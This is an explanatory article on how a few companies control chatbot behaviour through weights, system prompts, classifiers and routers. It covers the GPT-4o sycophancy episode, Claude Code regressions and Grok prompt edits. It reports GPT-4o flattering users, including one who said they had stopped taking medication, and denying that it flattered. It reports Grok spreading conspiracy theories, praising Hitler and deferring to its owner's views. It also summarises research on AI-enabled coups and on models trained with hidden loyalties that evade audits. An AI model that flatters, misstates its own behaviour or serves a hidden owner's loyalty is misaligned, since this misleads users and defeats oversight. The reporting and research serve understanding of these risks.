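# Concentrated control of AI systems: sudden changes for millions of users, lost versions and political pressure on model behaviour

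## How a hosted AI system's behaviour is set, and who can change it

Control of AI systems is concentrated in a few companies, which run the systems that a large part of the world consults. Each company can change or withdraw its system for all users at once. The systems are mostly chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and their Chinese counterparts. People use them to write, study and program, and many also ask them about politics. Owners and governments can press for changes in what a chatbot will say, or for its removal, and several did in 2025 and 2026.

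Almost all leading chatbots are hosted systems, which means that the provider, the company that runs the chatbot, keeps the software on its own computers and users receive only the answers. An open-weight model, by contrast, is one that anyone may download, keep and run. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, but the main models behind ChatGPT remain on its own servers.

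ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and close to a billion by the middle of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported more than 1 billion ChatGPT users. Google published *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) five days later. Claude's app is much smaller. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that it had 56 million monthly users in the second quarter of 2026, according to ICTbusiness' *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Monthly Users in Record Time*.

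Even a small change to a large AI service can affect many answers. If a service answers a billion messages a day and its provider changes a rule that affects 0.1% of answers, a million answers a day will be different. Yet a person who sends ten messages a day would get an altered answer only about once every hundred days, and would probably think nothing of it. ChatGPT was already receiving about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

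### From a question to its answer

When someone asks a chatbot whether the minimum wage should go up, several layers of software shape the answer, and the provider controls all of them.

The core of a hosted AI system is a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of one) after another. The model's weights, billions of numbers set during training, store what it has learned and determine how it responds. Conversations do not change them.

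Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, traces how training affects political answers. In pre-training, the first and by far the most expensive stage, the model learns to continue enormous quantities of text. It then holds a great deal of information but is a poor assistant. If asked for the capital of France, it may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany. The developer corrects this in post-training, which shapes how the model answers, refuses and behaves. The developer trains the model partly on sample questions paired with good answers, and surprisingly few are enough, about 13,000 in one study and 1,000 in another. Human raters also rank between four and nine answers to the same question, and the developer adjusts the weights so that the model produces the sort of answer that raters put first.

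Somebody has to make a political choice and write down whether a good reply to the minimum-wage question lays out both sides, takes one, or declines to answer. The raters apply those instructions along with their own judgment. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec and Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution, though Timoneda notes that developers disclose only part of the process. Nobody at the company plans some of the resulting behaviour. Raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, and models trained on their rankings learn to agree with whoever is asking, so a trade unionist and a shopkeeper may get different views on wages.

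Besides the weights, a hosted model's behaviour depends on its system prompt, a set of written instructions that the provider places before every conversation and that users often don't see. These instructions might cover the tone of answers, the current date and how to handle contested political questions. The model processes them together with the user's words, so adding a sentence to the prompt can change answers without any training. On January 22, 2026, OpenAI updated the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant, then one of ChatGPT's models, to make the model more conversational. xAI has also used system prompts to change Grok's political answers.

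A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that blocks or redirects certain requests or answers. It may stop a question before the main model receives it, or check the model's answer before it reaches the user. If the system refused to answer the minimum-wage question, the user couldn't be sure whether the refusal came from the model or from a classifier.

Many services also have a router, which picks the model that will answer. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router chose among several variants for each task, though Fortune (2025) reported that many users assumed GPT-5 was a single model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the choice depends on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training the router on users' behaviour, including when they switch models by hand.

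In September 2025 the company began testing a router for safety as well. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that a sensitive or emotional message could go to a different model, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder noted that the switch was obvious only to users who asked.

OpenAI has since reduced automatic switching. It ended the automatic use of reasoning models for free users, according to a release note that appears in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*. The Decoder reported that the function had become an optional setting by spring 2026. The model a user gets still depends on their subscription. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, when GPT-6 arrived in the chat window on October 7, 2026, subscribers to Plus and more expensive plans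 got GPT-6 Sol, while users of the free and cheapest plans got GPT-6 Luna, starting a day later. Two people who asked ChatGPT the minimum-wage question that week may well have received answers from different models.

Chance enters at the last step. For every candidate token i the model computes a score zᵢ. The software turns the scores into probabilities,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

and draws one token at random accordingly. The number T, the temperature, controls the spread. Close to zero, the token with the highest score nearly always wins; at higher values the less likely tokens get more of a chance, and one different word early on can send the rest of the answer another way.

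A provider can change some layers much faster and more cheaply than others. Providers rarely publish how long these changes take or what they cost, so the table gives order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Layer | Who can change it | Time | Cost | Could a user notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, through new pre-training | The provider's training teams | Months | Often above $100 million for a leading model | Usually, because the provider announces a new model |
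| Weights, through post-training | The provider's training teams and the people who write the raters' rules | Days to weeks | A small fraction of pre-training | From tone or refusals, perhaps; the name may stay the same |
| System prompt | Anyone at the provider with permission to edit the text | Minutes to hours | Next to nothing | Seldom, unless the provider publishes the prompt |
| Safety classifier | The provider's safety staff | Hours for a new threshold, weeks for a new classifier | Low | The user sees a refusal but not its origin |
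| Router | The provider's product and safety staff | Hours to days | Low; sending more questions to small models saves money | Only if the app shows the model's name or the user asks |

An owner or a government can therefore change a system's answers without a new model, as long as a few employees with access to the more easily changed layers cooperate. Changes can also be reversed quickly. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content.

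Accidental changes reach users in the same way as deliberate ones. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning before it answered, and accidentally did so even for people who had chosen the "Extended" setting. The company restored that setting on February 4. In the meantime, a customer could have seen worse answers to hard questions without knowing whether the weights, the prompt or something else was responsible. Similarly, Timoneda writes that an outside observer usually cannot tell which step produced a model's political answers.

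### What a user can inspect or keep

A user who suspects a change has little to examine. The weights stay on the provider's servers, the system prompt may be secret, and the classifiers and the router may leave no trace in the answer. Repeating the question once or twice cannot show whether the system has changed, because its answers are drawn at random. If a system favours a higher minimum wage in 70% of its answers and opposes it in 30%, two people who ask about it will get opposite answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) without any change to the system.

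Programmers have somewhat better tools. They reach models through an API, an interface for other software rather than for a person in a chat window. With many models, they can lower the temperature or request the probabilities behind an answer, which makes comparison over time much easier. But according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026 as its most capable model, supports neither.

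Saved conversations are a poor substitute for access to an old version of an AI system. A transcript records only the answers one person received on one occasion, so nobody can use it to establish how that version would have answered questions on other subjects.

The closest thing to a preserved version is a snapshot, a dated, fixed version of a model that the provider keeps available for a time. Programmers have to check which names they use, because some silently point to newer models. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* gives the example of claude-sonnet-4-5, which points to the most recent dated snapshot of that model, whereas claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 always means the one from September 29, 2025. (From the 4.6 generation on, Anthropic dropped the dates, and the short names are themselves fixed snapshots.) OpenAI's name "chat-latest" is designed to point to a current ChatGPT model,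 and OpenAI repointed it on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. Software that used the name throughout switched models each time without any change to its code. Google also has "latest" names, which it switches to each new release after two weeks' notice by email.

A model's behaviour can change even when its name does not. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing name, but warns that it may change the surrounding router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, which can occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at handling images. It kept the models' names and advised developers to rerun their tests.

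People who use the ordinary app have less assurance that the model will stay the same. In May 2026, OpenAI altered the style of GPT-5.5 Instant without changing its name. When it removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, existing conversations with them continued automatically on newer models. A month earlier, the withdrawal of GPT-4o had upset many users.

Providers eventually retire every snapshot, meaning they permanently withdraw it from the service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, generally available models get at least six months' notice, specialised variants three months, and preview models may get only two weeks. OpenAI can shorten these periods for safety or legal compliance. The first GPT-5 snapshot, from August 7, 2025, shuts down on December 11, 2026, after sixteen months. Some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity beyond the shutdown date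 through OpenAI's sales team, but this is of little help to individuals. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives at least 60 days' notice, after which requests to the retired model fail.

A user can keep a copy of an open-weight model for good, but running a large one takes expensive hardware. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. To answer questions at a reasonable speed, however, the model needs its weights in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. At 80 gigabytes per chip, the weights alone need thirteen chips, and the conversation needs further memory. Chips of this class have sold for tens of thousands of dollars each. Rounding every weight to half a byte reduces the number to seven, usually with some loss of quality. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with about 120 billion weights,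 takes up some 60 gigabytes at half a byte each and fits on a single chip. A university or a newspaper could preserve and run models in this way, which is one reason open weights are among the proposed safeguards.

### Three failures

The most obvious way an arrangement like this can fail its users is that the provider changes what the system will say or do for everyone at once, deliberately or by accident. Users often get no period in which to compare the new behaviour with the old.

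The loss of earlier versions is a separate harm, and even a sensible upgrade can cause it. When a provider retires a model, users who built a habit, a business or a research project on it can't bring it back, however much money or skill they have.

Political capture means that an owner, a party or a government controls a system's political answers for its own ends. It is the hardest of these failures to establish, because the same shift in answers can have different causes. A change in answers about a minimum wage could come from the correction of a factual error, an accident of training or a telephone call from a minister, and only the last is capture. Evidence about who wanted the change, and why, is usually inside the company. One failure can also make another worse. If a provider slants its system and then retires the unslanted version, it removes the best way to show the difference.

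### The argument from concentrated power

Some researchers go further and count control over AI among the catastrophic risks. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove an old check on tyranny. Anyone who wants to seize a state needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. AI that did their jobs would make their cooperation unnecessary. A head of state could replace staff with systems that obey one person. A few insiders at an AI company or in government could keep the strongest capabilities in hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion to themselves.

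Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also describe hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company could have a model trained to pass every test and serve customers well, but to advance that person's interests when it gets the chance. Their example is military robots that pass security checks and later carry out a coup. Such a loyalty would be in the model's weights, so reading the system prompt would not reveal it. Researchers have since deliberately trained models with hidden loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), tests that could only query the models mostly missed the loyalties, but checks of the training data reliably found the planted examples.

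Other researchers share the concern. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the AI systems that companies use internally, describes how political power could shift, without anyone intending it, to the companies that control advanced AI as governments come to depend on it for critical operations. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes a risk closer to chatbots, in which an executive who can build a loyalty into an AI system uses it to automate influence operations and so shape public debate. According to the report, the line between "editorial standards" and "enforced loyalty" is already blurred in human organisations.

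*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) cites political scientists who found that democracies now erode more often through executives who expand their own powers than through classic coups, so a coup may not be the most likely form of the danger. A government expanding its powers this way would not need robot soldiers, but it could benefit from influence over how a popular chatbot answers questions about a court ruling or an election.

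The coup argument is weak because it relies heavily on future technology. AI would have to do the work of a large part of an army or a civil service, and none of the cases from 2025 and 2026 came close to a seizure of power. The milder worry about public debate relies much less on future technology, since the chatbots and their billion users already exist. It depends on how much a slanted chatbot changes people's opinions and whether they would tolerate one.

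### The reply from competition

The best reason to doubt that a provider would turn its chatbot into a mouthpiece is that users might not put up with it. They can leave, and the provider would lose customers to its rivals. Hale reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) that ChatGPT's share fell below that level in June 2026, while more consumers chose Gemini.

Rival systems also differ enough to give users a real choice. In 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, Timoneda found that on abortion OpenAI's GPT took positions that matched each user's own, Google's Gemma refused every user, and Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost no one else. Users can also have some influence without leaving, as when OpenAI made routing optional after they objected to it.

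But switching is often partial. Sensor Tower found that Americans who installed Claude in early 2026 were using ChatGPT only 5% less a month later than in the preceding eight months, according to ICTbusiness. Most of them seem to have added Claude rather than replaced ChatGPT. People can also leave only over changes they notice, and someone who uses a single chatbot has no reason to suspect that another would answer differently. Competition should therefore do much more to deter a provider from making its product annoying than from slanting a few answers in a thousand. Competitors also cannot supply a model that its provider has withdrawn, and a government order can bind every provider in the country at once.

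Consumer choice matters even less in the coup scenarios, because the important customer there is the state. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's AI could not affect all of those systems.

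## Unintended changes: ChatGPT in April 2025 and Claude Code in spring 2026

Mistakes caused two of the best-documented changes to widely used AI systems. In late April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code, its tool for programmers, that worsened the tool's work. Users complained for weeks before the company explained the cause.

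### How ChatGPT came to flatter its users

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". In its release note, OpenAI mentioned memory, science problems and "subtle changes to the way it responds".

Over the weekend, users posted examples of absurd praise. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Other answers were dangerous. When a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered that it was proud of the user for speaking their truth, according to Georgetown Law's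 *Tech Brief* (2025).

Asking GPT-4o about the change was little help. BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o just got an upgrade that everyone immediately hated* (2025) reports that the chatbot denied being flattering when asked, and agreed there was a problem only after searching the web and finding other people's complaints.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode. OpenAI has not published how many people talked to the flattering version, but it was the default for about four days, so the number was probably in the hundreds of millions. Neowin (2025) reported that the update went only to ChatGPT, so programmers who used OpenAI's models through the API were not affected.

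In that first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It explained the mechanism on May 2, in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In one stage of post-training, several reward signals score the model's responses for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In the simplest case the total score is a weighted sum,

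R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

where each r is the score from one signal and each w is the importance that the developer gives it.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users, like the human raters, can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

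A small increase in the weight given to user approval can lead training to favour flattery. Suppose, with made-up scores, that an honest answer about a bad business plan gets 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, at 0.71 against 0.69. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 against 0.68, and training then pushes the model towards flattery.

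The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were probably not the only cause. OpenAI had also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem.

### What the tests missed

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the new model on standard sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred the responses of the winning candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back daily.

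This was weaker evidence than it seemed because the A/B test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, and the new training signal came from the same buttons. A model trained on that signal was therefore likely to do well on the test.

Some expert testers who talked to the model at length told OpenAI that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have confirmed this, although its own Model Spec discouraged flattery and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI launched the update because of users' positive reactions and later called that the wrong decision.

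Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, the technical term for this kind of flattery. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem in HH. If the employees are right, the company had a more specific warning than it admitted.

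Late on Sunday night, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, and the rollback took about 24 hours. Fortune reported that Altman said on Tuesday, April 29, that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow. All users had the older version by late that day, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*.

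That older version, from late March, was itself too flattering. Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates, and the restored version was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI kept the March version as the default until August, when it was replaced by GPT-5, which validated users less. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but an update that lasted a few days cannot account for all of them.

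### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code lets Claude read and edit a programmer's files and run commands. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the changes that made it worse were in the software around the model, and the API was unaffected. Claude Cowork and a kit for building agents used the same software.

The first change was to reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model reasons before it answers or acts. Some users had found that Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned for so long at high effort that the program seemed to freeze. In Anthropic's tests, the model was much faster and only slightly less intelligent at medium effort, so the company made medium the default on March 4, 2026.

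Anthropic did announce this change in a dialog inside the program, and the release note, reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, included instructions for subscribers on changing the setting. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more prominent, but most people stayed on medium. On April 6, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny on Hacker News, defended medium effort as a good compromise for most users. One programmer replied that he had learned of the new default only when output quality "nosedived", and that he had lost perhaps a day of work.

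Anthropic reversed the decision the next day, 34 days after making it. Some subscribers may have waited longer. Anthropic's April 7 changelog entry records a return to high effort for teams, enterprises and people who connect through an API key or a cloud platform, but does not mention individual subscribers.

The second change was a programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history so that the model can refer back to why it made earlier edits. To save money and time, Anthropic also stores recently processed text in a cache. It empties the cache after a period of inactivity, so when a user returns after a long break, the system has to process the whole conversation again. On March 26, Anthropic tried to reduce this work by deleting old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour.

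Instead, the program deleted Claude's earlier reasoning at every later turn of the session and kept only the most recent block. Claude went on editing files with less and less record of its reasons. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Some also reached their usage limits sooner, probably because the repeated deletions prevented the system from reusing cached text.

The error had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for Anthropic to reproduce. The company needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the error on April 10, after 15 days. The changelog entries for March 26 and April 10 do not mention the deletion of old reasoning or the fix.

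Users had also lost a possible source of clues when Anthropic stopped showing the model's reasoning by default earlier in the year. Cherny said this change affected only the display. Another commenter on Hacker News objected that he read the reasoning to catch Claude going in the wrong direction and stop it.

The third change added two sentences to the system prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so when Anthropic released the model on April 16, the company told it to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and no more than 100 in a final answer unless the task required more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. That day's changelog does not mention the limits, so users who noticed worse code had no obvious way to connect the problem to the limits.

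Anthropic found the damage while investigating the wider complaints. Its engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. In one test, the limit lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company removed the limit on April 20, four days after adding it.

The changes affected different people at different times, so users reported "wildly different symptoms", according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the normal variation in feedback. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic published its explanation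 on April 23, seven weeks after the first change, and reset all subscribers' usage limits. The software developer Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems".

The three causes may not explain everything. A user sent in transcripts of sessions run entirely at high effort, and Cherny found that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up details. He suspected a separate feature that lets the model decide how long to reason.

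### Ordinary business motives

OpenAI wanted a chatbot that people liked and returned to, and Anthropic wanted a faster tool that used fewer tokens. Neither company needed a political motive, yet OpenAI's April update changed the advice that a large share of ChatGPT's users received about their health, plans and quarrels. A flattering chatbot's political answers may shift too, so a sudden change in them is weak evidence of political capture on its own.

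Some of these changes were more deliberate than others. Anthropic did not mean to delete reasoning at every turn, but it lowered the default effort on purpose, knowing that this would reduce quality somewhat. Many customers suspected that the real reason was a shortage of computing power. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had strained its infrastructure, but it attributed the faults to specific technical causes and has said that it never intentionally degrades its models. Lower effort does save computing power, so outsiders can't easily tell the two explanations apart.

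The commercial pressure behind the ChatGPT update also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley told OpenAI's employees that the newer, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Does central control speed repair?

Central control helps when something breaks, because the company that sent a faulty change to everyone can also withdraw it for everyone. OpenAI reached all of ChatGPT's users with a prompt edit on a Sunday night. If hundreds of millions of people instead ran their own copies of a flawed model, each would have to learn of the flaw and install a replacement, and many never would.

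The dates support this argument for ChatGPT, but less so for Claude Code.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or repaired | Days | In the release notes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | April 24, 2025 | April 29, 2025 | 5 | Only as "subtle changes" |
| Lower reasoning effort | March 4, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | 34 | Yes |
| Discarded reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10, 2026 | 15 | No |
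| Limit on length | April 16, 2026 | April 20, 2026 | 4 | No |

Central control speeds up only the delivery of a fix. Someone must first notice the fault, find its cause and decide to act. ChatGPT's flattery was easy to notice and funny enough that users shared examples, so OpenAI had evidence within a weekend. Worse code is harder to recognise as a fault because a hard task or a badly worded request can produce similar results, and Anthropic took more than a week to trace the deleted reasoning. OpenAI's accidental cut to GPT-5.2's reasoning time in January 2026, also hard to notice, lasted 25 days. Statistical tests by outsiders might help find such faults sooner.

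Anthropic knew from the first day that it had changed the reasoning effort, and it heard complaints soon afterwards, but it took five weeks to decide to reverse the change. Meanwhile, any user who knew about the setting could restore high effort in seconds without waiting for Anthropic.

ChatGPT's users had no comparable way to return to the previous GPT-4o. OpenAI could restore that version because it had kept a copy, and the company later removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. If the earlier version had stayed in the menu, anyone who disliked the flattery could have switched to it on the Saturday.

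A quick repair also doesn't undo the earlier damage. Resetting usage limits compensated Claude Code's subscribers but did not correct the code they had already accepted. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, warned that inexperienced developers would miss the flaws and build serious defects into their products, according to Nolan. In July 2025, Georgetown Law asked how OpenAI had informed ChatGPT users that they had received answers of a kind the company itself considered a safety concern. It also noted that OpenAI had not arranged for independent verification of its fixes.

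Both companies also wanted to make these repairs, because customers were complaining in public and some were cancelling. Central control offers no such remedy when the provider's owner asked for the change and is satisfied with it.

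## Edits to Grok's instructions and the shift in its political answers

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and controls. People use it in an app or on X, Musk's social network, where anyone can tag Grok in a public thread and everyone can read the reply. Musk often complains on X about Grok's political answers and promises to change them, and xAI has let users read many of Grok's system prompts. Outsiders can therefore compare Musk's complaints with xAI's instructions and Grok's answers.

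Musk and xAI describe Grok as politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking", according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Some of the 2025 edits to Grok's prompt are hard to reconcile with either description.

### Two edits that xAI disowned

In February 2025, a few days after xAI released Grok 3, users on X found a new line in its system prompt: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok briefly left such sources out of its answers, as Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). It had previously named both men as leading sources of misinformation on X.

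Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said the employee thought the line would help and added it without asking anyone. He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out. He was glad that the company kept its prompts open, and users had indeed found the line by reading the prompt. But if his account is right, a single employee could shield the company's owner from criticism without anyone's approval.

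Removing the line may not have restored the old answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April in which Grok no longer repeated its criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Further training, different search results or chance could explain this. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to be open about its other means of control too.

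At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on X. Grok then began answering unrelated questions by writing about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory that Musk had repeatedly amplified. People who asked about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match or HBO's name changes got answers about attacks on white farmers. CNBC reproduced the behaviour and got a reply that nobody had programmed Grok to promote the theory. Other users got replies that it had instructions to treat the genocide as real, so Grok's answers were not reliable evidence of the cause.

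xAI announced on May 16 that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. Whoever made the change had got around the existing review, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, and xAI did not say what had happened to the people involved. The company restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also promised stricter reviews and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

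On May 15, Grok had also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. xAI did not say whether the edit had caused this too. The Decoder thought this was possible, because Grok had shown users what it presented as its temporary prompt, which said to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives". But a chatbot can invent such a text. By May 21, Grok was again using mainstream academic sources on both subjects.

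xAI twice said that staff had edited Grok's instructions without permission, and both times the edit suited Musk's interests or opinions. That is grounds for suspecting that the edits were ordered, but staff might also have made them unasked to please him. xAI published no evidence that would let outsiders tell which happened.

### July 2025: "politically incorrect" answers and the praise of Hitler

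Musk's involvement is much clearer in the summer. In June, a user on X complained that Grok was too progressive because it had described right-wing violence in America as deadlier than left-wing violence, which several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On July 4 he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". PolitiFact quotes two instructions that xAI added to the published prompt that weekend, telling Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Users soon accused Grok of tilting to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, 2025).

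At about 11 p.m. on July 7, a software update added obsolete instructions to those governing how Grok read posts on X. Over the next 16 hours, Grok praised Hitler, wrote antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes when nobody had raised the subject. xAI then switched off Grok's replies. Musk at first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

xAI apologised late on July 11 and gave a more technical explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. Its engineers had run experiments to find the sentences responsible and settled on three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another asked it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last asked for engaging, human-sounding replies. In a thread full of extremist posts, Grok had then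 echoed the extremists in order to be engaging. The fault resembles ChatGPT's flattery of April 2025, except that here anyone on X could read the results. xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system and published a new prompt.

The "politically incorrect" instruction from the holiday weekend was not among the three sentences, but The Decoder connects it with the outburst and reports that xAI withdrew it for a time. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison noted that the sentence about offending people, which xAI did hold responsible, never appeared in the published prompt history, so someone who had followed every public edit could not have found it. He attributed this to xAI publishing its prompts manually and suggested that it post each new one automatically.

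Grok 4, which Musk presented on July 9, looked up Musk's views before answering some questions. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed this by asking whether to colonise Mars. xAI said that when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions but that, as it was Grok 4, made by xAI, it should search for what the company or Musk might have said. If that is right, Musk's views influenced the answers without anyone writing them into the prompt. On July 15, xAI added an instruction that Grok's answers must come from its own analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI" (Willison, 2025).

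On July 11, xAI gave Grok a new prompt telling it to be more independent and "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". Grok had said on July 8 that the number of genders was potentially infinite, but under the new prompt it called that idea "subjective fluff" and gave the number as two. On July 15, xAI restored an earlier prompt that permitted politically incorrect answers.

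Musk wrote on July 12 that he had spent several hours working on the system prompt himself, but that "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes for Grok’s antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). He hoped a newly trained model would solve the problem. In another case, Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite cause of his, as WBUR (2025) reported. In this case the owner, not a rogue employee, announced the change because he disliked an answer, and the chatbot then gave users his own opinion.

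### The New York Times reconstruction

Single answers like these are easy to cherry-pick. In September 2025, The New York Times published a broader analysis based on 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. Its reporters asked Grok the questions through the API, with system prompts that xAI had used at different times. They collected thousands of answers, so chance variation between individual replies is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

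By July 11, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). That is at least 21 questions to the right and about 14 to the left. An instruction to be politically incorrect evidently does not move every answer in the direction its author wants. *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*, from heise online, also reports an exception to the rightward trend directly after the antisemitic posts.

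One of the questions was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to choose without neutral statistics. Under the July 6 prompt, it answered that the data associated the left with more violent incidents. Musk had promised a fix on this subject in June.

The Times also tested the version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which doesn't include the company's political instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concludes that deliberate editorial choices produced the public version's slant. This comparison is better evidence for that conclusion than a before-and-after test of the live chatbot would be, because the reporters could change the prompt while keeping everything else the same.

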